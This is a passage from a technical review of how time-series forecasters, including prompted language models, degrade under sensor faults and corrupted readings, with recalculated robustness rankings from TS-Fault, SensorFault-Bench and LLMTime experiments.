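In the pipe example, the 20-degree spike raises the seasonal forecast's MAE from 1.0 to 6.0 degrees. The absolute degradation is 5.0 degrees, the ratio is 6 and the relative degradation is 500%. The absolute degradation is the error the fault adds, which an operator needs to estimate the fault's cost. The ratio is how many times larger the error becomes, and because it has no unit, experimenters can compare it across datasets. The relative degradation gives the same information as a percentage change. It is negative if a model forecasts better from the faulty data, as ARIMA does (−1%) under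 TS-Fault's time-warped shock.

A ratio also depends on the error measure. Measured by MSE, the same spike raises the seasonal forecast's error from 1.5 to 111.5, a ratio of 74 instead of 6. TS-Fault and SensorFault-Bench compute their ratios from MSE. Averaged over all of TS-Fault, TimesFM's MSE grows 315-fold, but its MAE grows only 11-fold (from 0.436 to 4.887).

For quantile forecasts, the corresponding measure is the relative CRPS:

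$$\text{relative CRPS}_p = \frac{\mathrm{CRPS}_p}{\mathrm{CRPS}_c}.$$

The relative CRPS reflects damage to the predicted distribution that the point forecast doesn't show. If a fault caused the widening of the pipe's ninth-hour forecast described earlier, the ratio of absolute errors would be 1 but the relative CRPS would be 2. Rescaling the CRPS doesn't change this ratio if both runs use the same divisor. The relative CRPS doesn't show whether a distribution has become too wide or has moved away from the outcome. Distinguishing the two requires a separate check of how often outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. The relative CRPS differs from the relative scores on leaderboards such as fev-bench, which divide a model's loss by a baseline forecaster's.

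### How a ratio can mislead

The ratio divides by the clean error, so an accurate model can have a large ratio even when its error rises modestly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of N-BEATS and FEDformer, two dataset-trained neural networks. Under the TS-Fault faults, the MSE of N-BEATS rises from 0.449 to 21.59 and that of FEDformer from 1.072 to 24.29. The increases are similar, 21.1 and 23.2, but the ratios are 54.6 and 22.6. N-BEATS has the lower error with and without faults, yet its ratio makes it look more than twice as fragile.

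Averaging ratios over datasets can exaggerate the effect. Zhao and colleagues compute one ratio per dataset and average the six so that datasets with large errors don't dominate. For TimesFM, the six ratios are 148, 202, 258, 298, 334 and 2,090. Their mean is 555 and their median is 278. Dividing the model's overall fault-time MSE (162.7) by its overall clean MSE (0.516) gives 315.

The ratio of 2,090 comes from the electricity-load data. TimesFM's fault-time MSE on that data is 214, slightly lower than the 234 on ETTh1, but the published figures imply a clean MSE of about 0.10, compared with 0.70 on ETTh1. The ratio is therefore high mostly because TimesFM forecasts accurately from clean electricity data. On the same data, TimesFM's fault-time error is 25% higher than the last-value forecast's, but its ratio is 24 times as high.

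Cut-offs have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues call a result catastrophic if the error grows at least tenfold, and they count 884 such results, all in the two mechanism modes. On the electricity data, TimesFM would reach this cut-off with an MSE of about 1.03, roughly half the error of the last-value forecast on clean data. TimesFM's actual errors are so large that a different cut-off would hardly change the conclusion, but the choice could matter in a test with milder faults.

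A training method can improve a model's ratio of fault-time to clean error by making its clean forecasts worse. Windmann and colleagues trained TSMixer, a small neural forecaster, with random perturbations on the Beijing pollution data. Its ratio under the most damaging fault fell from 1.153 to 1.115, but its MSE rose from 0.359 to 0.464 on clean data and from 0.414 to 0.517 under the fault. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) warns of this problem for image classifiers, and counts an intervention as useful only if it improves accuracy on the altered images as well as robustness relative to clean accuracy.

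### Why SensorFault-Bench reports three numbers

For each model, Windmann and colleagues report the clean MSE, the worst-scenario degradation $D_w$ and the worst-scenario fault-time MSE. With $\mathcal{P}$ the set of eight faults,

$$D_w = \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p}{\mathrm{MSE}_c}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_w = \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathrm{MSE}_p .$$

The clean MSE, $\mathrm{MSE}_c$, measures the model's error when the sensors work. $D_w$ is the factor by which that error grows under the kind of fault that harms the model most, and $\mathrm{MSE}_w$ is the error under that fault. A model's clean error is the same for every fault, so the fault with the largest growth factor also has the largest error, and $\mathrm{MSE}_w = D_w \times \mathrm{MSE}_c$. Any two of the numbers therefore determine the third, but no single one is enough, as the results for the Traffic dataset show.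 The last two columns average over the eight faults instead of taking the worst.

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Worst-scenario degradation | Worst-scenario fault-time MSE | Mean degradation | Mean fault-time MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 | 1.087 | 1.381 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 | 1.081 | 0.740 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 | 1.071 | 0.778 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 | 1.111 | 0.639 |
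| TSMixer | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 | 1.113 | 0.702 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 | 1.296 | 0.587 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 | 1.293 | 0.778 |

PatchTST has the lowest clean error, DLinear has the lowest worst-scenario degradation, and ModernTCN has the lowest worst-scenario fault-time error. The seasonal forecast has the second-lowest worst-scenario degradation only because its clean error is so high. Its worst-scenario fault-time error is twice PatchTST's.

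When the size of the error matters, Windmann and colleagues give priority to fault-time error in choosing a model to deploy, and read it together with the other two numbers. Comparing models by $\mathrm{MSE}_w$ has a drawback, because the worst fault can differ between them. On Traffic, the worst fault is a stuck sensor for Chronos-2 and a gap in all channels for the other six models. An operator worried about one particular fault should compare the models' errors under that fault.

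Another option is to divide by a simple forecaster's error under the same fault. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) does this for image classifiers, with the early network AlexNet as the reference, and averages the results into a mean corruption error:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p}{\mathrm{MSE}_p^{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

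The formula here uses MSE, as Windmann and colleagues adapt it, with the seasonal forecast as the reference. Chronos-2 has the highest $D_w$ in the table, but it scores 0.561 on Traffic, so its error under faults is on average 44% below the seasonal forecast's. This measure shows whether a complex model is still worth using when the data are faulty. However, the result depends on the reference, since a fault that does not affect the seasonal forecast makes every other model look bad.

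### The correlation between clean accuracy and robustness

To test whether clean accuracy predicts robustness, Zhao and colleagues rank 21 forecasters on each and compute the Spearman rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{S}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The rank correlation between the clean ranking and the robustness ranking is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The clean ranking orders models by mean MSE on clean data. The robustness ranking orders them by median relative degradation over all test configurations, with the smallest first. The correlation is −0.544 ($p = 0.011$), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be less robust.

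Dividing by clean error lowers this correlation. Suppose a fault left all 21 models with the same fault-time error. The more accurate a model was on clean data, the higher its relative degradation would be. The correlation would therefore be −1, even though all the models would be equally accurate during the fault.

The table below therefore adds a ranking by mean fault-time MSE. We calculated this ranking from the published averages, and it does not appear in the TS-Fault paper.

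| Forecaster | Clean rank | Published robustness rank | $d^2$ | Fault-time MSE | Rank by fault-time MSE | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 1 | 7 | 36 | 21.59 | 4 | 9 |
| TimesFM | 2 | 18 | 256 | 162.7 | 20 | 324 |
| iTransformer | 3 | 21 | 324 | 83.16 | 11 | 64 |
| TimeXer | 4 | 16 | 144 | 87.98 | 13 | 81 |
| NLinear | 5 | 9 | 16 | 72.23 | 10 | 25 |
| PatchTST | 6 | 14 | 64 | 86.63 | 12 | 36 |
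| DLinear | 7 | 20 | 169 | 66.85 | 9 | 4 |
| TimesNet | 8 | 12 | 16 | 53.34 | 7 | 1 |
| TimeMixer | 9 | 19 | 100 | 90.08 | 14 | 25 |
| Nonstationary Transformer | 10 | 11 | 1 | 55.16 | 8 | 4 |
| Chronos | 11 | 17 | 36 | 165.6 | 21 | 100 |
| GRU | 12 | 3 | 81 | 0.775 | 1 | 121 |
| Moirai | 13 | 10 | 9 | 153.1 | 19 | 36 |
| LSTM | 14 | 2 | 144 | 0.780 | 2 | 144 |
| Autoformer | 15 | 8 | 49 | 24.19 | 5 | 100 |
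| TCN | 16 | 1 | 225 | 7.389 | 3 | 169 |
| Seasonal naive | 17 | 13 | 16 | 118.5 | 15 | 4 |
| ARIMA | 18 | 15 | 9 | 121.7 | 16 | 4 |
| Exponential smoothing | 19 | 6 | 169 | 126.7 | 17 | 4 |
| FEDformer | 20 | 5 | 225 | 24.29 | 6 | 196 |
| Last value | 21 | 4 | 289 | 129.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2,378 | | | 1,460 |

With 21 models, $n(n^2-1)$ is $21 \times 440 = 9{,}240$. The published ranks reproduce the published correlation, and the ranks by fault-time MSE give a value close to zero:

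$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2378}{9240} = -0.544, \qquad 1 - \frac{6 \times 1460}{9240} = +0.052 .$$

A correlation of +0.05 among 21 models is indistinguishable from zero. Zhao and colleagues report $p = 0.81$ for a correlation of 0.055 in one of their fault modes. In terms of the error users would get, TS-Fault shows no association between clean accuracy and performance under faults, rather than a reversal.

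The recalculation replaces the median with a mean and stops dividing by clean error. Further calculations from the same published figures show that the second change matters far more. Ranking by the mean degradation ratio, which keeps the division, still gives a correlation of −0.48, whereas ranking by mean absolute degradation, which drops it, gives +0.04. Fault-time MSE at the mildest of the five difficulty levels gives +0.06, so the most extreme tests aren't responsible either. Without the three foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai), the correlation with fault-time MSE is +0.22, compared with the published −0.509 for relative degradation.

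The contrast is sharpest for the time-warped shock, one of the two observation modes. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of +0.925 between the clean and faulted rankings in that mode, but the relative degradations they publish for it, rounded to whole per cents, give a correlation of about −0.65. For example, PatchTST looks less robust than the last-value forecast because its median loss is 13%, compared with 0%. But PatchTST is still much more accurate after that loss, because its clean error is less than half the last-value forecast's.

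Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that mean fault-time error ranks the models differently, but argue that clean accuracy does not predict robustness under either ranking. This is correct for the two mechanism modes, where the correlations are +0.032 and +0.055. But they also warn that choosing by clean accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. That would require a negative correlation with fault-time error, and there is none in the data. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, has a mean fault-time MSE of 21.6, compared with an average of 78.7 for all 21 models. TimesFM, the second most accurate, has 162.7.

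*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that image classifiers that are more accurate on original data are often also more accurate on altered data, but that this pattern can fail under some corruptions and sometimes reverses. To separate robustness from accuracy on the original data, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* fits the usual relationship between the two accuracies and counts a model as robust only if its accuracy on altered data is higher than the fit predicts. Windmann and colleagues tried an equivalent method for forecasting errors but consider it fragile because they had only seven forecasters per dataset.

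### Mean, median and worst case

The mean over all tests estimates the loss an operator should expect, provided the tests include each fault about as often as it occurs in practice. However, a few extreme results can dominate the mean. For the last-value forecast in TS-Fault, the two most severe difficulty levels contribute 75% of the mean fault-time MSE and the mildest contributes 2%. Zhao and colleagues ranked robustness by the median to keep extreme results from dominating.

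A model's median relative degradation across all 120 configurations combines two very different groups of results. Half of the configurations come from the observation modes, where no model's median exceeds 18%, and half come from the mechanism modes, where the medians reach 87,000%. The overall median therefore falls near the boundary between the mild and severe results and depends little on how bad the severe ones are. For example, a model with relative degradations of 0, 0, 0, 20, 5,000 and 50,000% has a median of 10%, while a model with 15, 15, 15, 30, 30 and 30% has a median of 22.5% and would rank as less robust.

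This probably explains some odd positions in the published ranking. TCN, a convolutional network, ranks first and the LSTM, a recurrent network, ranks second, although TCN's median loss in the regime mode is 900% compared with 9% for the LSTM, and its mean fault-time MSE is more than nine times as high. The last-value forecast ranks fourth with a mean fault-time MSE of 129.5. Zhao and colleagues also publish separate medians for each mode, which are more informative than the combined one.

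The worst case matters most to an operator who cannot afford a single severe failure. Zhao and colleagues define it as the highest expected loss over all possible settings $\Theta$ of a fault,

$$\mathrm{WC} = \sup_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(\mathcal{T}_\Theta(X)),Y)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $f$ the forecaster, but their tables report averages. $D_w$ in SensorFault-Bench is also only partly a worst case. It takes the worst of eight kinds of fault, but the score for each kind is already an average over mild and severe versions. A severe fault can therefore do more damage than $D_w$ indicates.

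The model with the lowest mean error can differ from the one with the lowest worst-case error. On Traffic, PatchTST has the lowest mean fault-time MSE, but ModernTCN has the lowest worst-fault MSE. The ranking can also depend on how severities are weighted. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, PatchTST had a lower worst-fault MSE than ModernTCN (0.624 against 0.666). This change did not affect which model had the lowest $D_w$ on any of the four datasets.

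A worst-case score can also vary more between training runs than the clean error does. Windmann and colleagues trained and tuned PatchTST on the Beijing data three times with different random seeds. The clean MSE was 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but $D_w$ was 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347. In the second run, they examined the 14 configurations whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best. Spikes were the worst fault for four of them, whose $D_w$ averaged 2.39, and noise was the worst for the other ten, whose $D_w$ averaged 1.33. The two groups had almost the same average clean test error (0.340 and 0.336), so clean accuracy was not useful for identifying the configurations vulnerable to spikes.

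## Language models reading numbers as text

Neither SensorFault-Bench nor TS-Fault ranks a prompted language model, so the evidence on these forecasters comes from separate experiments, most of which build on LLMTime. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for general models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. A faulty reading can affect the forecast at several points in the conversion from numbers to text and back.

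### From readings to text and back

LLMTime first shifts and rescales the context:

$$x_t \mapsto \frac{x_t-b}{a}, \qquad b=\min_t x_t-\beta\,\bigl(\max_t x_t-\min_t x_t\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the $\alpha$-percentile of the shifted readings $x_t-b$. For Llama 2 70B, Gruver and colleagues set $\alpha=0.99$ and $\beta=0.3$ and kept three decimals. With these settings, the pipe's eight readings give $b=16.4$ and $a=15.46$, so the first reading of 20 degrees becomes 0.232. LLMTime then drops the decimal points and puts commas between the readings:

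> 232, 491, 879, 620, 297, 556, 1009, 620

The seventh number has four digits because LLMTime scales by a high percentile instead of the maximum. A few numbers in the prompt are therefore longer than the rest, which makes it easier for the model to produce values larger than any in the prompt.

A language model processes text in units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it has enough numbers. A perfect forecast for the pipe would be 362, 556, 944, 750, which converts back to 22, 25, 31 and 28 degrees with a rounding loss of less than 0.02. Gruver and colleagues draw about 20 continuations, use the median at each step as the point forecast and take the quantiles from the spread. Taking the median limits the effect of an odd continuation, but it can't correct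 a fault in the input record, because every continuation starts from that record.

On three collections of benchmark data, LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest MAE without training on the series. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to produce simple, repetitive continuations, which suits seasonal data. They add that only about 300 readings fit into the models' context windows, and that LLMTime forecasts each channel of a multivariate dataset separately. This is a disadvantage when a sensor fails, because the model can't compare the faulty channel with healthy ones.

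### How a small change alters the tokens

Most language models split numbers into irregular chunks rather than single digits, because their tokenisers build a vocabulary from character sequences that are common in the training text. Gruver and colleagues give the example of 42235630, which GPT-3's tokeniser splits into 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can produce a completely different split.

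Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary contains the ten digits and the chunks 19, 32 and 320. A reading of 32.0 degrees, written as 320, is a single token. A reading of 31.9 degrees, written as 319, becomes the two tokens 3 and 19. The readings differ by a tenth of a degree but have no token in common.

LLMTime avoids this for GPT-3 by putting spaces between the digits, so each digit becomes its own token. Llama 2 already splits numbers this way, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse. GPT-4 uses a different tokeniser, and the spacing doesn't work on it. GPT-4's CRPS was much higher than GPT-3's on the eight Darts series, a standard collection of short real-world records. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokeniser and partly to the training that turned GPT-4 into a chat assistant. The chat versions of Llama 2 also tended to forecast worse than the versions without that training.

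Even with one token per digit, similar numbers can have quite different tokens. Going from 320 to 319 changes two of the three digits, while going from 320 to 920 changes only one. The model has to learn from text that the first digit matters most.

Rescaling adds another route for faults. The offset $b$ depends on the smallest and largest readings, so a single spike can change every number in the prompt. If the pipe's seventh reading jumps from 32 to 52 degrees, the string becomes:

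> 239, 339, 489, 389, 264, 364, 1038, 389

Seven of the eight readings are still correct, but the digits of all eight have changed. The faulty reading is hard to spot by its size because the largest number has only risen from 1009 to 1038, while the other readings have moved closer together. In a longer context, one spike would barely affect the percentile $a$, but it would still shift the offset $b$. Setting $\beta=0$, one of the options Gruver and colleagues tried for GPT-3, stops an upward spike from changing $b$.

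### A text marker for missing readings

Text can represent a missing reading directly. LLMTime writes "NaN", short for "not a number", in place of the missing value, so the gap becomes a flagged fault. The marker does the same job in text as a validity mask does for a time-series foundation model. If the pipe's record lacks hours 4 to 6, the prompt is:

> 231, 489, 876, NaN, NaN, NaN, 1005, 618

Gruver and colleagues tested this format by removing readings from series and forecasting with Llama 2 70B. They gave conventional forecasters the same series with the gaps filled by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side. As more readings went missing, the likelihood that the conventional methods assigned to the data fell quickly, while Llama 2's fell less. On CRPS, which scores the forecasts themselves, Llama 2 was competitive with the methods that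 used interpolation but not clearly better.

This comparison changes both the forecaster and the treatment of gaps, so the result suggests that a language model can cope with marked gaps, but not that marking them is better than filling them. To measure the value of the marker alone, experimenters would have to give Llama 2 the same record with "NaN" in the gaps and with interpolated values.

### Tests with corrupted readings

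Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, ran the most direct tests of how prompted language models handle corrupted data. They noticed that LLMTime had done well on data with very little noise, such as series computed from mathematical functions. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to functions scaled between 0 and 1, GPT-4's near-perfect forecasts became much worse.

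They then corrupted recorded series in three ways. Gaussian corruption adds a random amount to a reading, and constant corruption adds a fixed amount. "Missing" corruption replaces the reading with a constant, often zero. The appendix to the paper makes clear that this is a substituted value and not a marker, so the fault is silent. With zeros in hours 4 to 6, LLMTime would encode the pipe's record as:

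> 713, 810, 955, 231, 231, 231, 1003, 858

The prompt contains no sign that three readings are missing. The zeros also squeeze the five good readings into the range from 713 to 1003, compared with 231 to 1005 in the version with markers. The poor scores under "missing" corruption don't contradict the LLMTime result, because Gruver and colleagues tested gaps that the model could recognise, while Park and colleagues tested false readings.

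For comparison, they trained two small linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, only on the context that the language model received. To get enough training examples from one context, they cut it into overlapping slices. In their tests on ETTm2, a record from an electricity transformer, each 384-step context yields 193 slices per channel, or 1,351 over seven channels. Each slice has 96 input steps and 96 steps to predict. The linear models therefore have almost as little data as the language models, but their parameters can be fitted to that series.

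The table gives the MAE on eight series that Park and colleagues describe as coming from the Monash archive, a large public collection.

| Forecaster | Clean | Gaussian | Constant | "Missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
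| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

On clean data, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B have slightly lower errors than the two linear models. Under every kind of corruption, all six language models have higher errors than both linear models. GPT-4's error rises by 5% under Gaussian noise, 13% under constant corruption and 31% under "missing" corruption, while DLinear-S's error never changes by more than 1%.

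Corruption harms some language models much more than others. Gaussian noise raises the error of Llama 3 8B by 43% but barely changes that of Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's mean squared error falls from 1.537 to 1.409 under Gaussian noise and to 1.429 under "missing" corruption. This model had the highest error on clean data and therefore the least accuracy to lose. Llama 3 70B has about the same error under Gaussian noise as Llama 2 7B, so a larger model isn't necessarily more robust.

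Park and colleagues report neither the size of the noise nor the share of readings they corrupted in this experiment, so we can't place the results on a severity scale such as SensorFault-Bench's or use the three columns to determine which kind of fault is worst. The sample is also small, with eight series of 144 to 900 values each. The Darts collection used by Gruver and colleagues also contains eight series, the longest with 900 values, so the "Monash" data may be that collection.

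### Robust or merely insensitive

In a further test, Park and colleagues added a sine wave to the same series or replaced the series with one. Adding the wave raised GPT-4o's MAE from 0.673 to 0.786, and replacing the series raised it to 0.907. GPT-4's accuracy fell similarly. The linear models' errors again barely changed, which is suspicious because the input contained no information about the true future if a sine wave replaced the whole context. With the series replaced, DLinear-S's error was 0.706, compared with 0.707 on the original data.

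Either the replacement covered only part of the context, or the linear models made very little use of the original readings. In the second case, their flat scores would partly reflect insensitivity to the input, as with the last-value forecast in TS-Fault. A forecast identical for every input would have a degradation ratio of exactly 1.

Fault-time error avoids this problem, and by that measure the linear models still win in the Monash tests. They also do well on ordinary data. When Park and colleagues had GPT-4o forecast ETTm2's main variable over the whole test period, its MAE was 0.339, compared with 0.139 for RLinear-S. The linear models' robustness is plausibly real, because a model fitted to hundreds of slices averages over the noise in them. Park and colleagues cite theoretical work which finds that training on absolute or squared errors tolerates such noise.

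### Possible causes

Park and colleagues suggest that tokenisation makes language models sensitive to noise, because a small change in a number can greatly change the model's internal representation. They didn't test this, and they list the mechanism as an open question.

The paper's own results only partly fit this explanation. If irregular chunks were the main cause, Llama 2 should be less affected than GPT-4, because it gives each digit its own token. This holds under "missing" corruption, where performance worsens by 17% for Llama 2 70B and 31% for GPT-4. But Llama 2 70B worsens more than GPT-4 under Gaussian noise (8% compared with 5%) and constant corruption (22% compared with 13%). The models also differ in size, training data and chat training, so the comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. Giving one model the same corrupted series in several number formats could isolate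 it.

Another possible explanation is the preference for repetition that Gruver and colleagues describe. A model that has read 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 can copy the earlier 1.0 without doing any arithmetic. If noise turns the later readings into 4.3 and 8.5, the model no longer has an exact match to copy from. This would explain why the damage was so striking on noiseless functions, where the context follows an exact rule until the experimenter adds noise. It also suggests that a stuck sensor could be especially harmful, because a run of identical readings is the easiest pattern to continue, but none of these experiments tested one.

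### Filtering and longer contexts

One remedy is to smooth the readings before writing them into the prompt. Park and colleagues tried two filters with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A Gaussian filter replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours. An exponential moving average uses only the current and earlier readings and gives less weight to older ones.

Smoothing reduces the error from a fault but spreads it to other readings. Suppose an exponential moving average gives equal weight to the new reading and the previous average. The pipe's 20-degree spike in hour 7 then causes an error of 10 degrees in hour 7 and 5 degrees in hour 8, although the sensor recorded hour 8 correctly. The table gives the MAE on three datasets with and without the filters.

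| Forecaster | Filter | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o | Gaussian | 0.200 | 0.372 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o | Moving average | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gaussian | 0.266 | 0.432 | 0.174 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Moving average | 0.243 | 0.377 | 0.169 |
| DLinear-S | None | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
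| RLinear-S | None | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

The filters lower the error in six of the twelve comparisons and raise it in the other six. The Gaussian filter lowers GPT-4o's error on ETTm2 but raises Llama 3.1's. The better of the two linear models beats every filtered language model on all three datasets. Park and colleagues added no faults in this trial, so it measures the effect of filtering ordinary recorded data. Filtering might help more when the data is badly corrupted.

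Even the differences in the table are uncertain. To limit costs, Park and colleagues forecast only the last window of each channel, so the ETTm2 column is based on seven forecasts per model. On those seven windows, changing one sampling setting affected GPT-4o's error more than either filter did. Raising top-p, which controls how many unlikely tokens the software excludes, from 0.8 to 1.0 increased the error from 0.232 to 0.283.

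Giving the model more history did not reliably improve its forecasts. On artificial series made of repeating waves, Park and colleagues increased the context from two periods to nine, which improved the language models slightly and DLinear-S a lot. On recorded data, doubling the context from 384 to 768 steps raised GPT-4o's error with LLMTime prompts by 42% on ETTm2, 6% on exchange rates and 10% on weather. Prompting the model to reason step by step or showing it worked examples also gave mixed results.

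### Adding noise on purpose

If noise harms these models, it is surprising that adding more could help. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, add a small random amount to every reading before encoding the series in the LLMTime format:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\alpha^2\sigma_x^2).$$

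Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the series, and $\alpha$ is a noise level between 0.001 and 0.05. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the percentile in LLMTime's rescaling. The method generates several noisy versions of the prompt, collects ten forecasts and takes the median at each step. For the pipe, a noise level of 0.02 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 degrees. This moves each number in the encoded string by about 5, so 491 might become 496.

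Yin and colleagues tested nine language models on ETTh2, another transformer record, with noise levels of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. They report that the MAE falls in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and level, but the size of the gain is erratic. GPT-4 improves by 23% at the lowest level, gets 2% worse at the next, and improves by 11%, 29% and 3% at the remaining three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improves by 63% at 0.005 but gets 4% worse at 0.02. DeepSeek-V3 never improves by more than 4%.

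All these figures come from one 96-step window of one ETTh2 variable. The main results also use whichever noise level did best on the test data, which an operator couldn't know in advance. Picking the best of five attempts would produce an apparent gain even if the noise did nothing.

A table in the paper's appendix allows an estimate of the effect without this selection. Yin and colleagues tested six noise distributions on ETTh2 and listed a noise-free error for each. The six noise-free runs should measure the same thing, but their MAE ranges from 0.147 to 0.173, with a mean of 0.159. The 30 runs with noise have a mean MAE of 0.136, an average improvement of about 14%, compared with 21% for the best Gaussian level against its own baseline. The gain looks real on this window, but it is smaller than the headline figure, and the noise-free runs vary by more than the average gain.

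The paper also offers a proof that noise reduces a well-trained model's error. It compares the expected forecast $f$ with the target $h$ through the inequality

$$\mathbb E\bigl[f(\tilde x)-h(x)\bigr] \le f(x)-h(x).$$

This inequality compares signed differences between the forecast and the true value, so noise can satisfy it while making the error larger. If the true value is 25, noise that lowers the average forecast from 24 to 23 satisfies the inequality, since −2 is less than −1, but doubles the error. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. The 2026 version of the paper, which Yin and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL with the word "Prompting" added to the end of the title, reports that the improvement also holds on several new real-world datasets from outside the models' training data.

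### Whether the noise results conflict

The results of Park and colleagues conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, and a difference in noise level isn't enough to explain why. GPT-4 was harmed by noise of 0.001 on functions scaled from 0 to 1, which is within the range of relative noise levels that Yin and colleagues found useful.

The type of data probably matters more. Even slight noise destroys the exact rule that a noiseless function follows. Recorded series already contain noise, so adding a little more removes no exact pattern and may stop the model from copying accidental runs of digits. Yin and colleagues similarly attribute their gains to noise pushing the model towards underlying patterns and away from superficial features of the numbers.

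Yin and colleagues also draw new noise for different versions of the prompt, so its effects partly cancel in the median. Sensor noise, however, is fixed in the record. Every forecast made from that record shares it, so taking the median doesn't cancel it.

The findings are therefore compatible, but noise injection has not been shown to protect against faults, since Yin and colleagues evaluate it on ordinary data. Testing it as a remedy would require corrupting a record and comparing forecasts from it with and without the added noise. Both sets of experiments show that changes too small to matter to an operator can move a language model's forecast considerably.

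### When the accompanying text is wrong

Language models are attractive partly because a prompt can include text as well as readings. When the pipe's readings jump by 3 degrees, a maintenance note could show whether the sensor slipped or someone turned up the boiler, which the readings alone do not show. But a note can also be wrong. If the sensor has slipped and the note about a hotter boiler belongs to another building, a seasonal forecast based on the note has an MAE of 2.5, compared with 1.0 for one that subtracts the jump.

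Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, tested how wrong text affects forecasts on MUSE-Bench, a benchmark of 14 datasets that pair series with news, events, holidays and other information. They corrupted each text record by either replacing it with irrelevant text or assigning its event to the wrong time, with equal probability. The table gives the errors of four forecasters that read text, scaled so that the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.

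| Forecaster | Readings only | With original text | With wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoT | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
| GPT4MTS | 1.081 | 0.973 | 1.075 |
| TESS | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| TaTS | 0.955 | 0.942 | 0.957 |

In this test, wrong text removes 82% of the benefit that the original text gives VoT and 95% of the benefit it gives GPT4MTS. TESS benefits only slightly from the original text and loses about a quarter of that benefit. Only TaTS does worse with wrong text than with no text, by 0.3%.

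This may not hold for prompted language models. All four forecasters are trained on the dataset, so they can learn from past data how much weight to give the text. A prompted model has no such training and might rely much more on a confident but false note. The corruption was also random, and a plausible note about the right machine with the wrong date could do more harm than an irrelevant news item.

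### Newer models and forecasting agents

The newest language models in the fault tests by Gruver and colleagues and by Park and colleagues are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. It is unclear how far the results apply to current models, which are much better at arithmetic and can write code to inspect a series. The numerical results for 2026 models in MUSE-Bench are poor, and they come from unmodified data. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 26B to forecast directly, their errors were 8.5 and 10.0 times the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 4.6 times for a forecast of zero at every step.

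Errors that large probably reflect the prompt or the answer format as well as the models' ability, since much older models came close to linear ones in the Monash tests. They do show that a newer model isn't necessarily a better forecaster. We would also learn little from a fault test of these two models in this set-up, because their forecasts are already worse than a row of zeros and have hardly any accuracy to lose.

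A language model can instead leave the numerical work to other software. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly choose an action, such as searching for documents or running a forecasting model, and use the result to choose the next. LLMTime is the simplest case in their scheme, with a single step and no tools. Xu and colleagues list sensitivity to small input changes among the weaknesses of language-model forecasters. They also cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

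If such an agent passes a faulty record unchanged to Chronos-2, the forecast will have all of Chronos-2's weaknesses. If it cleans the record first, it can remove a spike or mark a gap, but it may also delete a real change. To tell a fault from a real change, it would need outside evidence such as a maintenance log.

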